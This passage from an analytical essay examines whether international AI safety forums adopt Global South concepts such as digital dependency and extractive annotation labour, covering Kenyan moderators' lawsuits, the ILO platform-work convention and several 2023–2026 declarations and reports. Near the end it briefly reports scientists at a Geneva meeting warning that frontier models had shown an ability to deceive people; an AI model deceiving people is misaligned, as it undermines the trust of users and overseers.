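Open-weight models also show why an assessor might want the concept of dependency. Their producers cannot monitor how people use them, and a malicious user can remove the safeguards, so they look worse than closed models to someone who considers only misuse. The same features protect users in Senegal or India from being cut off. An assessor who knows only about the misuse risk may recommend restrictions without realising what people abroad would lose. The concept doesn't determine how to weigh that risk against the protection, and for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the risk might well be greater.

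### The lesson of East Asia

Later history has counted against the strongest versions of dependency theory. In the 1960s the economist André Gunder Frank argued that close ties with the capitalist centre produced underdevelopment, and that poor countries did best when those ties were weak. South Korea and Taiwan then grew rich by exporting manufactured goods to the centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC began in 1987 with technology and capital from the Dutch company Philips. It is now the dominant maker of advanced chips, and Nvidia depends on it for production.

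Growth in South Korea and Taiwan refutes the claim that dependency is permanent or rules out growth, though Cardoso and Faletto never made that claim. Both governments directed credit, protected some industries and bargained hard with foreign companies over technology, so open markets alone don't explain their success. Whether AI offers a similar route to growth is uncertain. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, and the United Nations panel thinks it may take coalitions of countries to pool enough money, data and computing power.

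East Asia's experience is evidence against a common remedy, which is to keep foreign products out and make everything at home. Brazil tried this with small computers, reserving the market for Brazilian firms from the late 1970s until the early 1990s. The firms trained many engineers, but their customers paid far more than the world price for older designs. "Sovereign AI" could have similar results. Wachter suggests smaller models and alliances between countries instead of a race with the American companies. An assessor can accept that dependency is a harm and still think that a national frontier model would waste money.

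### Dependency and the "AI divide"

International documents more often use the term "AI divide", meaning the gap between people with and without access to AI. Southern institutions use this language too. Okolo and Raji say the African Union's 2024 strategy lists the AI "access gap" among its structural risks, and they use both terms themselves. Access is a real problem, since by the figures they cite, only 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide.

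A divide is a difference in what two groups have, while dependency is a relation in which one group has power over the other. A divide can exist between two countries that have never had contact. The distinction affects what counts as progress. If an American company gave every Kenyan school free access to its model, the divide would shrink, but the schools' dependency would grow unless they could also change suppliers and test what they were using. The paying customer in South Africa had access to the model on 11 June, and so was on the better-off side of the divide, but lost that access the next day.

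A broader definition of the divide can cover some of this. The United Nations panel includes infrastructure, talent and governance in its definition, and warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access while losing practical control. It even mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". If "divide" always meant this much, the choice between "divide" and "dependency" would matter less. Whether replacing one with the other can amount to refusing a concept is a separate question. But "divide" still suggests a shortage on one side, and gives readers little reason to ask what the other side gains or who can withdraw what.

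Mbaya's *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (2026) contrasts two cases that would look the same in an index of access. In Mankosi, a rural community in South Africa, telephone companies saw little profit in building a network, so residents worked with university researchers to build their own solar-powered one. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, people had devices, connections and skills, but Anthropic didn't offer Claude there, so they reached it with software that disguised their location. In September 2026, after approaching the company, the government announced that Claude was officially available. Neither side explained what had changed. The Congolese now have access, but they don't know why they lacked it before or what might lead Anthropic to take it away.

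## Extractive annotation labour

Scholars produced most of the work on data colonialism, and economists and officials developed the idea of dependency. Annotators and content moderators have formed unions, gone to court and researched their own workplaces, so their concepts draw much more directly on experience of the harm.

### What annotators do

The simplest annotation is labelling. Someone outlines every pedestrian in a street photograph or types out a recording in Swahili, and a model learns the task from thousands of such examples. Other annotators read or watch material that may be violent, sexual or hateful and mark what kind it is. Developers use these marks to filter the training data and to train a separate model that detects similar material in users' requests and the main model's answers.

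Developers also need people to rate language models' answers, usually by choosing the better of two replies to the same question. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a "reward model" to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model until its replies score well. Annotators write example answers too. As models have improved, developers have turned to programmers, doctors and lawyers to supply harder problems and expert solutions.

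Developers usually either hire an outsourcing firm, which employs annotators in an office, or put tasks on an online platform, where people at home earn a small sum for each one. Both arrangements may involve subcontractors, so an annotator deciding whether a sentence is hateful may never speak to whoever wrote the definition. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* summarises interviews by The Verge with more than two dozen annotators, who complained of low pay, uncertain schedules and deep secrecy.

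Content moderation is related to data annotation. Moderators decide whether a post may stay on Facebook or TikTok, and platforms can use their decisions to train automatic filters. Outsourcing firms have sold both moderation and annotation, and much of the material is similar. Evidence about moderators' health therefore applies fairly well to annotators who filter violent material, but hardly at all to those who outline pedestrians in images.

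### Sama's contract with OpenAI

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME on work Kenyans did for OpenAI before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI had signed contracts worth about 200,000 dollars with Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled passages describing child abuse, murder, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. Workers told Perrigo that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70.

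OpenAI paid Sama 12.50 dollars an hour, and the workers took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars, or 11 to 16 per cent of the fee. Sama replied that workers could earn up to 3.74 dollars, and that the fee also paid for buildings, managers and quality checks. It is therefore too simple to say that a rich developer paid Kenyans two dollars an hour, since most of the difference between the fee and their pay arose inside the contractor. But OpenAI chose the contractor, and some of the overheads would have existed in any office.

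Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate OpenAI project that involved collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal. The workers then lost either their jobs or the bonus they had earned for reading explicit text.

### The moderators in court

Sama also moderated Facebook for much of Africa. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes Wabe, a moderator who had taught science to university students in his home country. A few weeks into the job, he saw his friends' faces in the material he was reviewing. Moderating African posts requires people who know the languages and the places, and those people are also the most likely to know the victims.

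Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022 over working conditions. The next year Sama made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant, and a large group of them brought a second case. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ them. Foxglove, which supports the claimants, reports in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that Judge Byram Ongaya rejected this argument in June 2023 and called Meta the moderators' "true employer". The legal blog Conflict of Laws explains that the judge based this partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software to review content.

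Meta entered mediation in August 2023 but reached no settlement, and in December a judge found that it was not in contempt of court for failing to pay the dismissed moderators, as DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported. On 22 April 2026 the court ordered a Meta director and several other witnesses to appear for cross-examination in the combined cases, which now have 187 petitioners besides Motaung. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) lists the petitioners' allegations, including forced labour, human trafficking and harm to mental health. The court has not yet decided whether they are true, more than four years after Motaung sued.

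The strongest evidence of harm comes from Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that he assessed 144 of the 185 people then in the claim and classed 81 per cent as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) cites medical reports from the court records, which describe symptoms lasting at least a year after people had left the job and at least 40 moderators misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines.

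Kanyanya examined volunteers who were suing for damages and had no comparison group of similar Nairobi workers, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often moderation causes PTSD. But volunteering can't explain the whole figure, because even if every claimant he didn't examine had been healthy, about 63 per cent of all the claimants would still have had severe PTSD. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports. It said that its contracts set expectations about counselling, training and fair pay, and that moderators could blur images or view them in black and white.

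Research outside the lawsuit suggests that the problem isn't limited to one Nairobi office. For a 2025 report, the labour rights group Equidem interviewed more than a hundred labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, many of whom described anxiety, depression or panic attacks. Such interviews can't establish how common these symptoms are either.

The complaint is not unique to the Global South. In Barcelona, a union has asked a court to cancel 2,062 redundancies at another of Meta's moderation contractors. More than half of those workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The dispute resembles the one in Nairobi, and in both cases workers call the dismissals retaliation. Critics can reasonably say that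 the harm falls on people with little power over their employers, many, but not all, of whom live in the South.

### Low-paid, exploitative, extractive

Critics often describe the same jobs as low-paid, exploitative and extractive, but the three terms refer to different problems. Work is low-paid when the wage falls short of some standard, such as the legal minimum or the cost of living. It is exploitative when an employer takes unfair advantage of a worker's weak position, which can happen even at a decent wage. It is extractive when the lasting gains go elsewhere, leaving the workers and the place where they live with the lasting burdens.

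Labour can be badly paid or exploitative without being extractive. A struggling café in Nairobi may pay badly without exploiting anybody. A landlord who makes a tenant work off a debt exploits her, but the proceeds may stay in the neighbourhood. Content moderation can be extractive even if the pay is good, because the platform keeps the benefit of a cleaner service while a moderator with PTSD, her family and the local hospital bear costs that continue after her contract ends. Odongo reports that each moderator had medical cover worth about 50,000 shillings (roughly 390 dollars).

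Annotation isn't extractive just because companies keep the labels, since nearly all employees give up what they make. A car worker doesn't own the cars, and a programmer's code may earn money for decades after she has left. The case for calling annotation extractive depends much more on how the work harms annotators. It is strong for people who filter violent material and weak for people who outline pedestrians, unless critics can show that those workers also suffer some lasting harm.

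Defined this way, the concept supports conclusions that a concern about wages doesn't. Doubling a moderator's pay would not treat her PTSD or oblige anyone to pay for treatment two years later. An assessor who counts jobs would record a new moderation centre as a benefit to Kenya and might never ask about the former staff.

The distinction also shows gaps in existing ratings. *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited*, by Ankers Brailsford, describes how Fairwork, a research project on how companies treat workers, rates data-work firms on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. These are good tests for low pay and for much exploitation, but a firm could do well on all five while its clients kept every lasting gain. The principle on conditions would capture some of the damage to health.

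### Concepts that workers made themselves

Carmita Wood found a name for what had happened to her by talking to other women, but the contracts of Nairobi's moderators discouraged such conversations. Odongo reports that many signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from discussing their work with friends or relatives, and that some could not explain to a therapist what was causing their symptoms. After one news story, Sama told staff by email to refer all journalists to their managers.

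This kind of secrecy makes it harder for people to form concepts as well as to spread them. The companies that wrote the contracts are at fault here, not a risk assessor who never heard from the workers.

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators working for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed Africa's first content moderators' union, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Their employers sold these services to competing companies under separate contracts, but the union treated deleting videos from TikTok and labelling text for ChatGPT as one occupation with shared injuries. None of the client companies had offered this classification of AI's harms. The speaker at the Data Labelers Association who called workers "products" also reclassified annotators, whom companies count as a cost of making a model, as something the companies use up.

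The largest collection of such ideas is the Data Workers' Inquiry, which the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin launched. The sociologist Milagros Miceli, who leads it, had spent years interviewing annotators, including Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. Their conditions didn't improve, and she came to think her research had also taken from them: "I built a career on those data workers' stories."

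In the Inquiry, workers do the research. Each chooses the questions, studies their own workplace with colleagues for two to four months, and is paid for all the hours. The project lists 19 such researchers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, who have produced essays, documentaries, comics and podcasts on subjects ranging from sexual abuse at work to unionising. Krystal Kauffman, one of the workers on the launch panel, later co-wrote an academic paper about the method with Salim Wagner and colleagues, *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. The paper calls for moving AI research itself away from "extractive practices", so the word "extractive" now applies to scholars as well as technology companies.

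The Inquiry recruits people who already belong to unions, works councils or advocacy groups, so it can show which concepts organised workers use but not how many annotators share them. Its method also comes from a European Marxist tradition, through institutes in rich countries, which may have influenced the workers' vocabulary. The concept still meets the condition of origin, because reshaping a concept is enough, and people who choose their own questions and publish their own answers have done at least that. Of the three concepts, extractive annotation labour meets the condition most securely.

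Other Kenyan organisations have since developed the idea. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, published a statement entitled "How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour". *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the statement called for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing. The statement's title expresses the extractive complaint by describing Kenya as paying for Meta's conduct, whereas governments usually describe outsourcing as bringing money into a country.

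The Kenyan state has its own interests in annotation work. When moderators sued, Sama took the problem to Kenya's president, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* by Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026). They count at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, and say the terms of many remain hidden from the public. A forum that asked only the Kenyan government about annotation might therefore hear more about jobs than about injuries.

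### The case for these jobs

Defenders of outsourcing point out that the pay compares well with other available work. Some moderators told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that they earned 60,000 shillings (about $414) a month, several times the lowest legal wage in Nairobi. According to court documents, moderators earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 in other countries. But a pay gap between countries doesn't prove unfairness, since a bus driver in Nairobi also earns a fraction of what one in Chicago does.

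The comparison is less favourable for the lowest grades. Odongo's figure of 21,000 shillings a month matches the basic salary that TIME reported for junior labellers on the OpenAI contract. With bonuses, these labellers took home at least 1.32 dollars an hour after tax for work that involved reading about child abuse all day, when the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was 1.52 dollars. Even the better-paid moderators' wage looked good only while they stayed well, since 414 dollars a month would cover little of the cost of years of psychiatric care.

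Defenders also say that adults signed these contracts freely. The 97 Nairobi workers who wrote to President Biden wanted more such jobs, which is good evidence that they didn't regard the work as worthless. But people can choose a job sensibly and still have a complaint about its terms. Few people think that a miner's decision to accept a dangerous job relieves the mine's owner of the duty to provide helmets. Consent also depends on knowing what the work involves, and secrecy agreements make it hard for applicants to find out from anyone who has done it.

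A newer defence is that the problem is disappearing. Developers now pay specialists far more to write and check difficult answers, and models do some of the rating. In December 2022 Anthropic described "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and revises its own replies using written principles, then judges which replies are less harmful. People still rated how helpful the replies were. If software can label descriptions of torture, nobody has to read them for 1.32 dollars an hour, which would be a real gain.

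It would do little for the people who did the reading earlier. Workers also lose their jobs to automation and lost contracts. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after failing to keep its work for Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Those jobs had depended on one client's decision, a small example of the dependency that officials worry about in cloud computing.

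### The labour conference of June 2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, gives representatives of workers and employers a vote alongside governments. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It is the first binding international standard specifically for platform work. It binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after the second ratification.

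The ILO's Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention doesn't contain the word "annotation", but explanations of the convention include such work. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* mentions online data annotation for AI, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists "data work". This reading is sound for people who pick up labelling tasks on a platform at home, because the convention applies to online work and to both employees and the self-employed.

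The convention covers many annotators, but perhaps not salaried staff at outsourcing firms, such as the Nairobi workers whose cases made the work famous. A "digital labour platform" must use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work, so a firm whose team leaders hand out the tasks might not qualify. If the client's software assigns the posts and times the decisions, lawyers could argue that the client is the platform and the contractor an intermediary, much as Judge Ongaya relied on Facebook's software to identify the true employer. Governments may also exclude limited categories of workers or platforms where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise.

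Its protections match the three complaints unevenly:

| Complaint | What the convention provides |
|---|---|
| Low pay | At least any applicable minimum wage for employees; for everyone else, governments need only consider it |
| Exploitation | Collective bargaining, correct classification of employment, limits on unlawful dismissal |
| Extraction | Prevention of work-related illness; control over workers' personal data, but no share in what they produce |

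Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* concludes that freelance crowdworkers can still be paid piece rates below the minimum wage. The Convention allows workers to withdraw from an imminent and serious danger, which De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, interprets as protecting an online worker who stops viewing harmful content. He advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and others may read the clause more narrowly, since PTSD can build up over thousands of images without any single image being an obvious danger. The general duty to prevent occupational disease may be more useful.

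The convention offers least on extraction. Bot Populi points out that the convention protects workers' personal data but has relatively little about their interest in the data they produce. An annotator who labels a violent video gains no claim to the label, because it isn't personal data about her. The delegates took up much of what platform workers had said about power at work but very little of what annotators say about who keeps the gains.

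The vote doesn't divide neatly between North and South either. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, while those of Britain, Canada, Japan and India abstained. Still, an international body in which workers had votes learned much of their account and wrote part of it into law. This makes it harder for a frontier-risk forum to claim that it had no access to these ideas, although its members might reasonably answer that the ILO is the right place to address them.

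### Why safety depends on annotators

That answer is weaker because annotation bears on the risks the forums study. Developers have relied on annotators to make models safe. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors who wrote example answers and ranked the model's replies. Of the 19 who answered a survey, nearly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Sama's workers in Nairobi supplied the examples for a filter against violent and sexual text. In both cases, workers unknown to most users helped determine what the safeguard treated as harmful.

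Annotators' working conditions could affect how well a model learned. Facebook's moderators had 70 seconds for each decision at first and 50 later, and Odongo notes that this pace made mistakes more likely. An annotator under similar pressure might approve a dangerous reply, and a reward model trained on that judgement would then treat the reply as acceptable. Even careful annotators disagree, and the InstructGPT labellers chose the same reply only about 73 per cent of the time.

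The evidence that poor working conditions for annotators make models less safe is indirect. Developers can collect several ratings of the same reply and check annotators' work, and AI raters have taken over some of the judging, so a badly run office in Nairobi doesn't necessarily produce an unsafe model. The loss of information is clearer. Annotators see early which instructions contradict each other and which kinds of harm the categories miss, especially in languages that the developer's staff can't read, but a moderator who isn't allowed to describe her work to a therapist is unlikely to describe it to a safety institute.

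## What the forums' own texts take up

Staff at a safety institute could learn that work like a Nairobi moderator's exists without meeting a moderator, because the first international assessment of advanced AI described it in 2024, including the graphic content and heavy workloads. Two years later, the same series of reports introduced data workers as people who prepare training data. Texts like these are the best evidence on two of the six conditions, availability (whether a forum could have learned a concept) and non-uptake (whether it fails to use it).

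### Four grades of uptake

A text can fall short of uptake by different amounts, so each text here gets a separate grade for each concept:

- Absent: the text contains neither the concept nor a description of the harm.
- Described: the text reports the harm in other words.
- Named: the text uses the concept's name or a close equivalent, but would classify and measure the same things without it.
- Used: the concept affects what the text counts as a risk, how it groups risks or what it measures.

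Only the grade "used" counts as full uptake. The grades don't rank texts by how much good they do. A careful description of moderators' trauma might help the moderators more than a single mention of "data colonialism" would.

The search terms for data colonialism were words beginning with "colonial", along with "extraction", "appropriation" and "data sovereignty". For digital dependency they were "dependence", "reliance", "lock-in" and "sovereignty", and for annotation labour they were "annotation", "labelling", "moderation", "data work", "ghost work" and "labour". Someone has to read every match, because the American spelling "labor" also matches "collaboration", which appears in almost any diplomatic text, and the three matches for "dependen" in the Paris Call are all inside "independent".

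A mention of a "digital divide" doesn't count here as a description of dependency, because a gap in access is not the same thing. Under a less strict rule, a few texts would move up a grade.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. None of the three concepts appears in the declaration. The word "frontier" appears eight times, while "digital divide" and "development gap" appear once each, in a paragraph about helping developing countries build up their use of AI.

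The declaration divides AI's problems into two groups, and later forums have kept the division. One group includes human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, which the signatories call "critically important". The other is "particular safety risks" at the frontier, such as deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration's closing agenda covers only the second group. Data colonialism and digital dependency would most naturally fit in the first group, so the signatories could have accepted both as serious problems without putting either on the agenda.

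The signatories also agreed that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances". The African Union did something like this in its July 2024 AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji describe as setting out four kinds of risk: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. The last includes the erosion of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity. The environmental category reflects the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies.

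So before the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out, an official body had already classified AI's risks by what had gone wrong in Africa. But none of the four categories, as Okolo and Raji describe them, is based on data colonialism, digital dependency or annotation labour. Their chapter warns of "technological colonialism", which shows that African governments and scholars of Africa don't always choose the same concepts.

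### What happened to "ghost work"

The three versions of the *International AI Safety Report* treat data workers differently. The earliest, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), used the term "ghost work" for human labour that most users of a product never notice, such as content moderation, proofreading and data labelling. According to the report, AI companies often rely on workers in lower-wage countries, who may face graphic content, erratic schedules and heavy workloads, with little chance of moving on to something better. It concluded that this can harm marginalised workers and widen the disparity in who benefits from general-purpose AI.

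That passage is close to the extractive complaint, though it doesn't use the word "colonial". It mentions the burden on the workers and the unequal distribution of the gains, and lacks only the claim that the burden lasts after the job ends.

In January 2025, the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) again covered ghost work, in its discussion of a "global AI R&D divide", meaning countries' unequal ability to do AI research and development. It described ghost work as mostly hidden labour, "often in precarious conditions", and added that such work can offer opportunities to people in low- and middle-income countries. Because the report treated the divide as a systemic risk, data workers' situation counted towards a listed risk, but the report didn't classify harm to annotators as a risk in its own right.

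The 2025 report attributed the divide mainly to unequal access to computing power and the concentration of skilled researchers in the United States and China. It said that efforts to widen access to computing were unlikely to narrow the divide much, and that rising development costs would probably widen it. It also noted a lack of evidence about workable solutions. A separate section on market concentration warned that if many organisations relied on a few companies' models, one fault could affect all of them at once. This is part of digital dependency, but a shared technical fault is a different danger from a supplier deliberately cutting a country off.

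The February 2026 edition lists only two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. It has no section on the research divide or on market concentration. It keeps some facts about the divide, such as Bengio and colleagues' report that probably less than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But it now uses these facts to describe how unevenly AI has spread, and no longer to support a risk with its own heading.

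Data workers also remain in a table of the stages of building a model. Bengio and colleagues write that "developers and data workers" collect, clean and standardise the training data. They add that data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning need a lot of human labelling, which makes this stage sensitive to labour costs, platform policies and rules on cross-border contracts. A regulation protecting annotators in Kenya would appear in this account as something that might affect the supply of labels. The summary and introduction don't mention the people who do the labelling. Neither does the discussion of what remains unknown about how companies develop AI, which is mostly about secrecy over data, models and safety practices.

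The 2026 edition still mentions the workers as part of production, but its summary, list of risks and account of how developers build models no longer mention the harm to them. A mention of that harm in a later chapter could still raise the grade from "absent" to "described", but it would not restore the research divide to the list of risks.

### How the editions state their scope

The 2025 edition covered the risks of general-purpose AI broadly. Bengio writes in the foreword that the team narrowed the 2026 edition "following extensive consultation" to what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. According to the introduction, policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited. Bengio also wanted the report to complement the work of the new United Nations panel.

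A footnote acknowledges that the new scope is narrower and gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics the 2025 edition also covered. These are only examples, but a reader who relied on the footnote wouldn't learn that the report had dropped the research divide. The definition of emerging risks also doesn't settle which social harms belong in the report. The report still covers effects on jobs and on people's capacity to think for themselves, although neither comes only from the most advanced models.

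In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the edition reviews "concentration of power" along with labour markets and human autonomy, but the contents list has no section on concentration of power. For the Global South, Vaishnaw asks for inclusion, open models and fair access to computing power and data. Granting these requests would reduce dependency in some cases, but Vaishnaw presents them as a matter of access and doesn't mention who could take that access away.

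### The network of institutes

The network of AI safety institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten were members in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose research, testing, guidance and inclusion as priorities in its mission statement. Under inclusion, the members planned to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", so that more people could take part in the science of AI safety. None of the three concepts appears in the statement. The members recognised the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity, but described inclusion mostly as a transfer of tools from themselves to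 everyone else. They didn't mention learning from other countries what the tools should look for.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator.

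*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out the members' agenda after the change. It lists eight points of agreement about how to test AI. Seven cover general good practice, such as having a clear objective and reporting uncertainty. The eighth is that tests should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one place may fail in another. The three concepts are again absent, but the eighth point addresses a common complaint from the South.

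The members didn't decide whether all evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to harm in the real world. Some evaluators already use them. This open question matters more for the charge than anything the members agreed on, because a tester who writes a risk model has to say what counts as harm and to whom. Risk models are therefore the most obvious place for a concept like digital dependency to enter. For example, a tester could ask what would happen to a hospital in Dakar if its supplier withdrew the model overnight. That question doesn't come up when a tester reports only a score on a public benchmark.

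In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains to outside evaluators how to run automated tests using existing benchmarks. It mentions none of the three concepts, and none of its 27 references is about them. "Human labour" appears once, as a cost for evaluators to consider alongside computing. The guidance also tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgements, and automated scanners of test records against human labels. The method therefore relies on annotation, but the document does not discuss the annotators.

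The document's silence on annotators' working conditions is weak evidence of ignorance, because a manual on running benchmarks has little reason to discuss them. Its treatment of language is harder to explain. The opening sentence mentions that AI crosses languages, but none of the steps calls for testing in more than one language or culture, although the members had agreed on such testing five months earlier. The general advice to imitate real conditions of use could cover it, but only if the evaluator thinks of language as one of those conditions.

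The writers do recognise that methods shape what people measure. They warn, much as critics of the forums might, that automated grading favours what a machine can easily score and may push aside "the construct of genuine interest".

Members have also published posts on questions left over from February. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic settings, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to prioritize when money is short. France's institute advises evaluators to establish first what decision a test will inform, and for whom. Kenya's institute wrote none of the three posts. The next priority is the capabilities of AI agents.

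### Two declarations in 2026

India hosted the first of these summits to take place in the Global South. Ninety countries, 12 of them African, endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses none of the three concepts, nor the words "risk", "harm", "safety" or "data". "Voluntary" appears ten times. "Sovereignty" appears once, in a phrase about respecting it, and "workforce" appears twice, in connection with training people to use AI.

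The declaration's main theme is access. It calls for affordable AI resources so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI", and for removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure. Help with developing AI would reduce dependency somewhat, as would the testing tools the network offers. But the declaration doesn't describe dependency as a harm or annotation as work that people do.

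A Southern host evidently doesn't guarantee the use of Southern concepts. The endorsers included the United States and China, and a text that 90 governments can accept tends to leave out accusations against any of them. India's government may also have preferred to talk about growth, as Kenya's did when discussing outsourcing. Either way, critics can't attribute the omission simply to Northern assessors refusing to listen.

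The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is much closer to Bletchley in its concerns. The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Sierra Leone is the only African government on the list, and neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also promise to report serious incidents and warn one another about them.

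The Paris Call contains none of the three concepts. Its closest passage expresses the hope that the institutes' network can make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". That would help governments that can't judge the systems they use, an inability that is one part of digital dependency.

Some of the commitments would probably be different if their drafters had considered dependency. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. Five months earlier, people around the world had lost access to two Anthropic models without warning, yet the text doesn't cover notifying users or keeping essential services running. It also defends open-weight models for their benefits to "research, innovation and safety", but doesn't mention that they protect users abroad from being cut off.

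The promise to protect whistleblowers covers "employees and other relevant stakeholders" who have concerns about systemic risks. An annotator at an outsourcing firm could qualify as a stakeholder if she reported that rushed ratings were making a model unsafe. It is much less clear that the promise would cover a complaint about her own trauma.

### A body with a wider mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a useful comparison because its mandate covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and human rights and culture as well as security. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, four are from Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chairs it with Bengio. In its preliminary report, the panel says it focuses on some of the most pressing issues and doesn't try to cover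 everything.

Dependency is the only one of the three concepts that appears in the panel's executive summary, which describes most member states as dependent on systems they can't build or inspect. One of the report's headings also describes the AI divide as a matter of "capacity to influence" AI's development as well as access. Dependency therefore gets a grade of "named". The panel uses it to explain who is exposed to harm, but doesn't give it a heading among its findings or try to measure it. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that the panel attributed the South's heavier share of AI's risks partly to dependence on foreign technology.

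The panel's executive summary doesn't contain the word "colonial" or any term for data labelling. In it, the panel does warn about "cultural or linguistic erasure" and about wealth shifting from labour to capital. So a broader mandate and a much larger share of members from the Global South brought in one of the three concepts and some related concerns. It's hard to know whether the mandate or the membership made the difference, since the panel has both and the *International AI Safety Report* has neither.

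The panel and the *International AI Safety Report* also share people. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Panel members affirm only broad agreement with the panel's own report, so none of the three necessarily endorses its sentence about dependency. But they almost certainly know of it, so the concept's absence from a future edition of the *International AI Safety Report* would be harder to excuse than its absence from the last one.

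### What delegates said in Geneva

The panel presented its report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, describes a safety session on making national rules compatible. Scientists there warned that frontier models had shown an ability to deceive people, and a middle group of countries argued for common standards. Most Southern governments talked about power and capacity instead.

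A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's speaker demanded frameworks that reflected conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister argued that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks. This adds to the concept of digital dependency, because a country without testing facilities can't produce the results that might persuade others of a problem.

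According to Orembo, all three asked who decides what safety means, and none complained about data colonialism or annotation labour. That question comes before any particular concept of harm. Costa Rica had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier, but the declaration contains nothing like the Costa Rican minister's point. Pakistan and South Africa are not on the list of endorsers. The list doesn't include reasons, and they may not have taken part.

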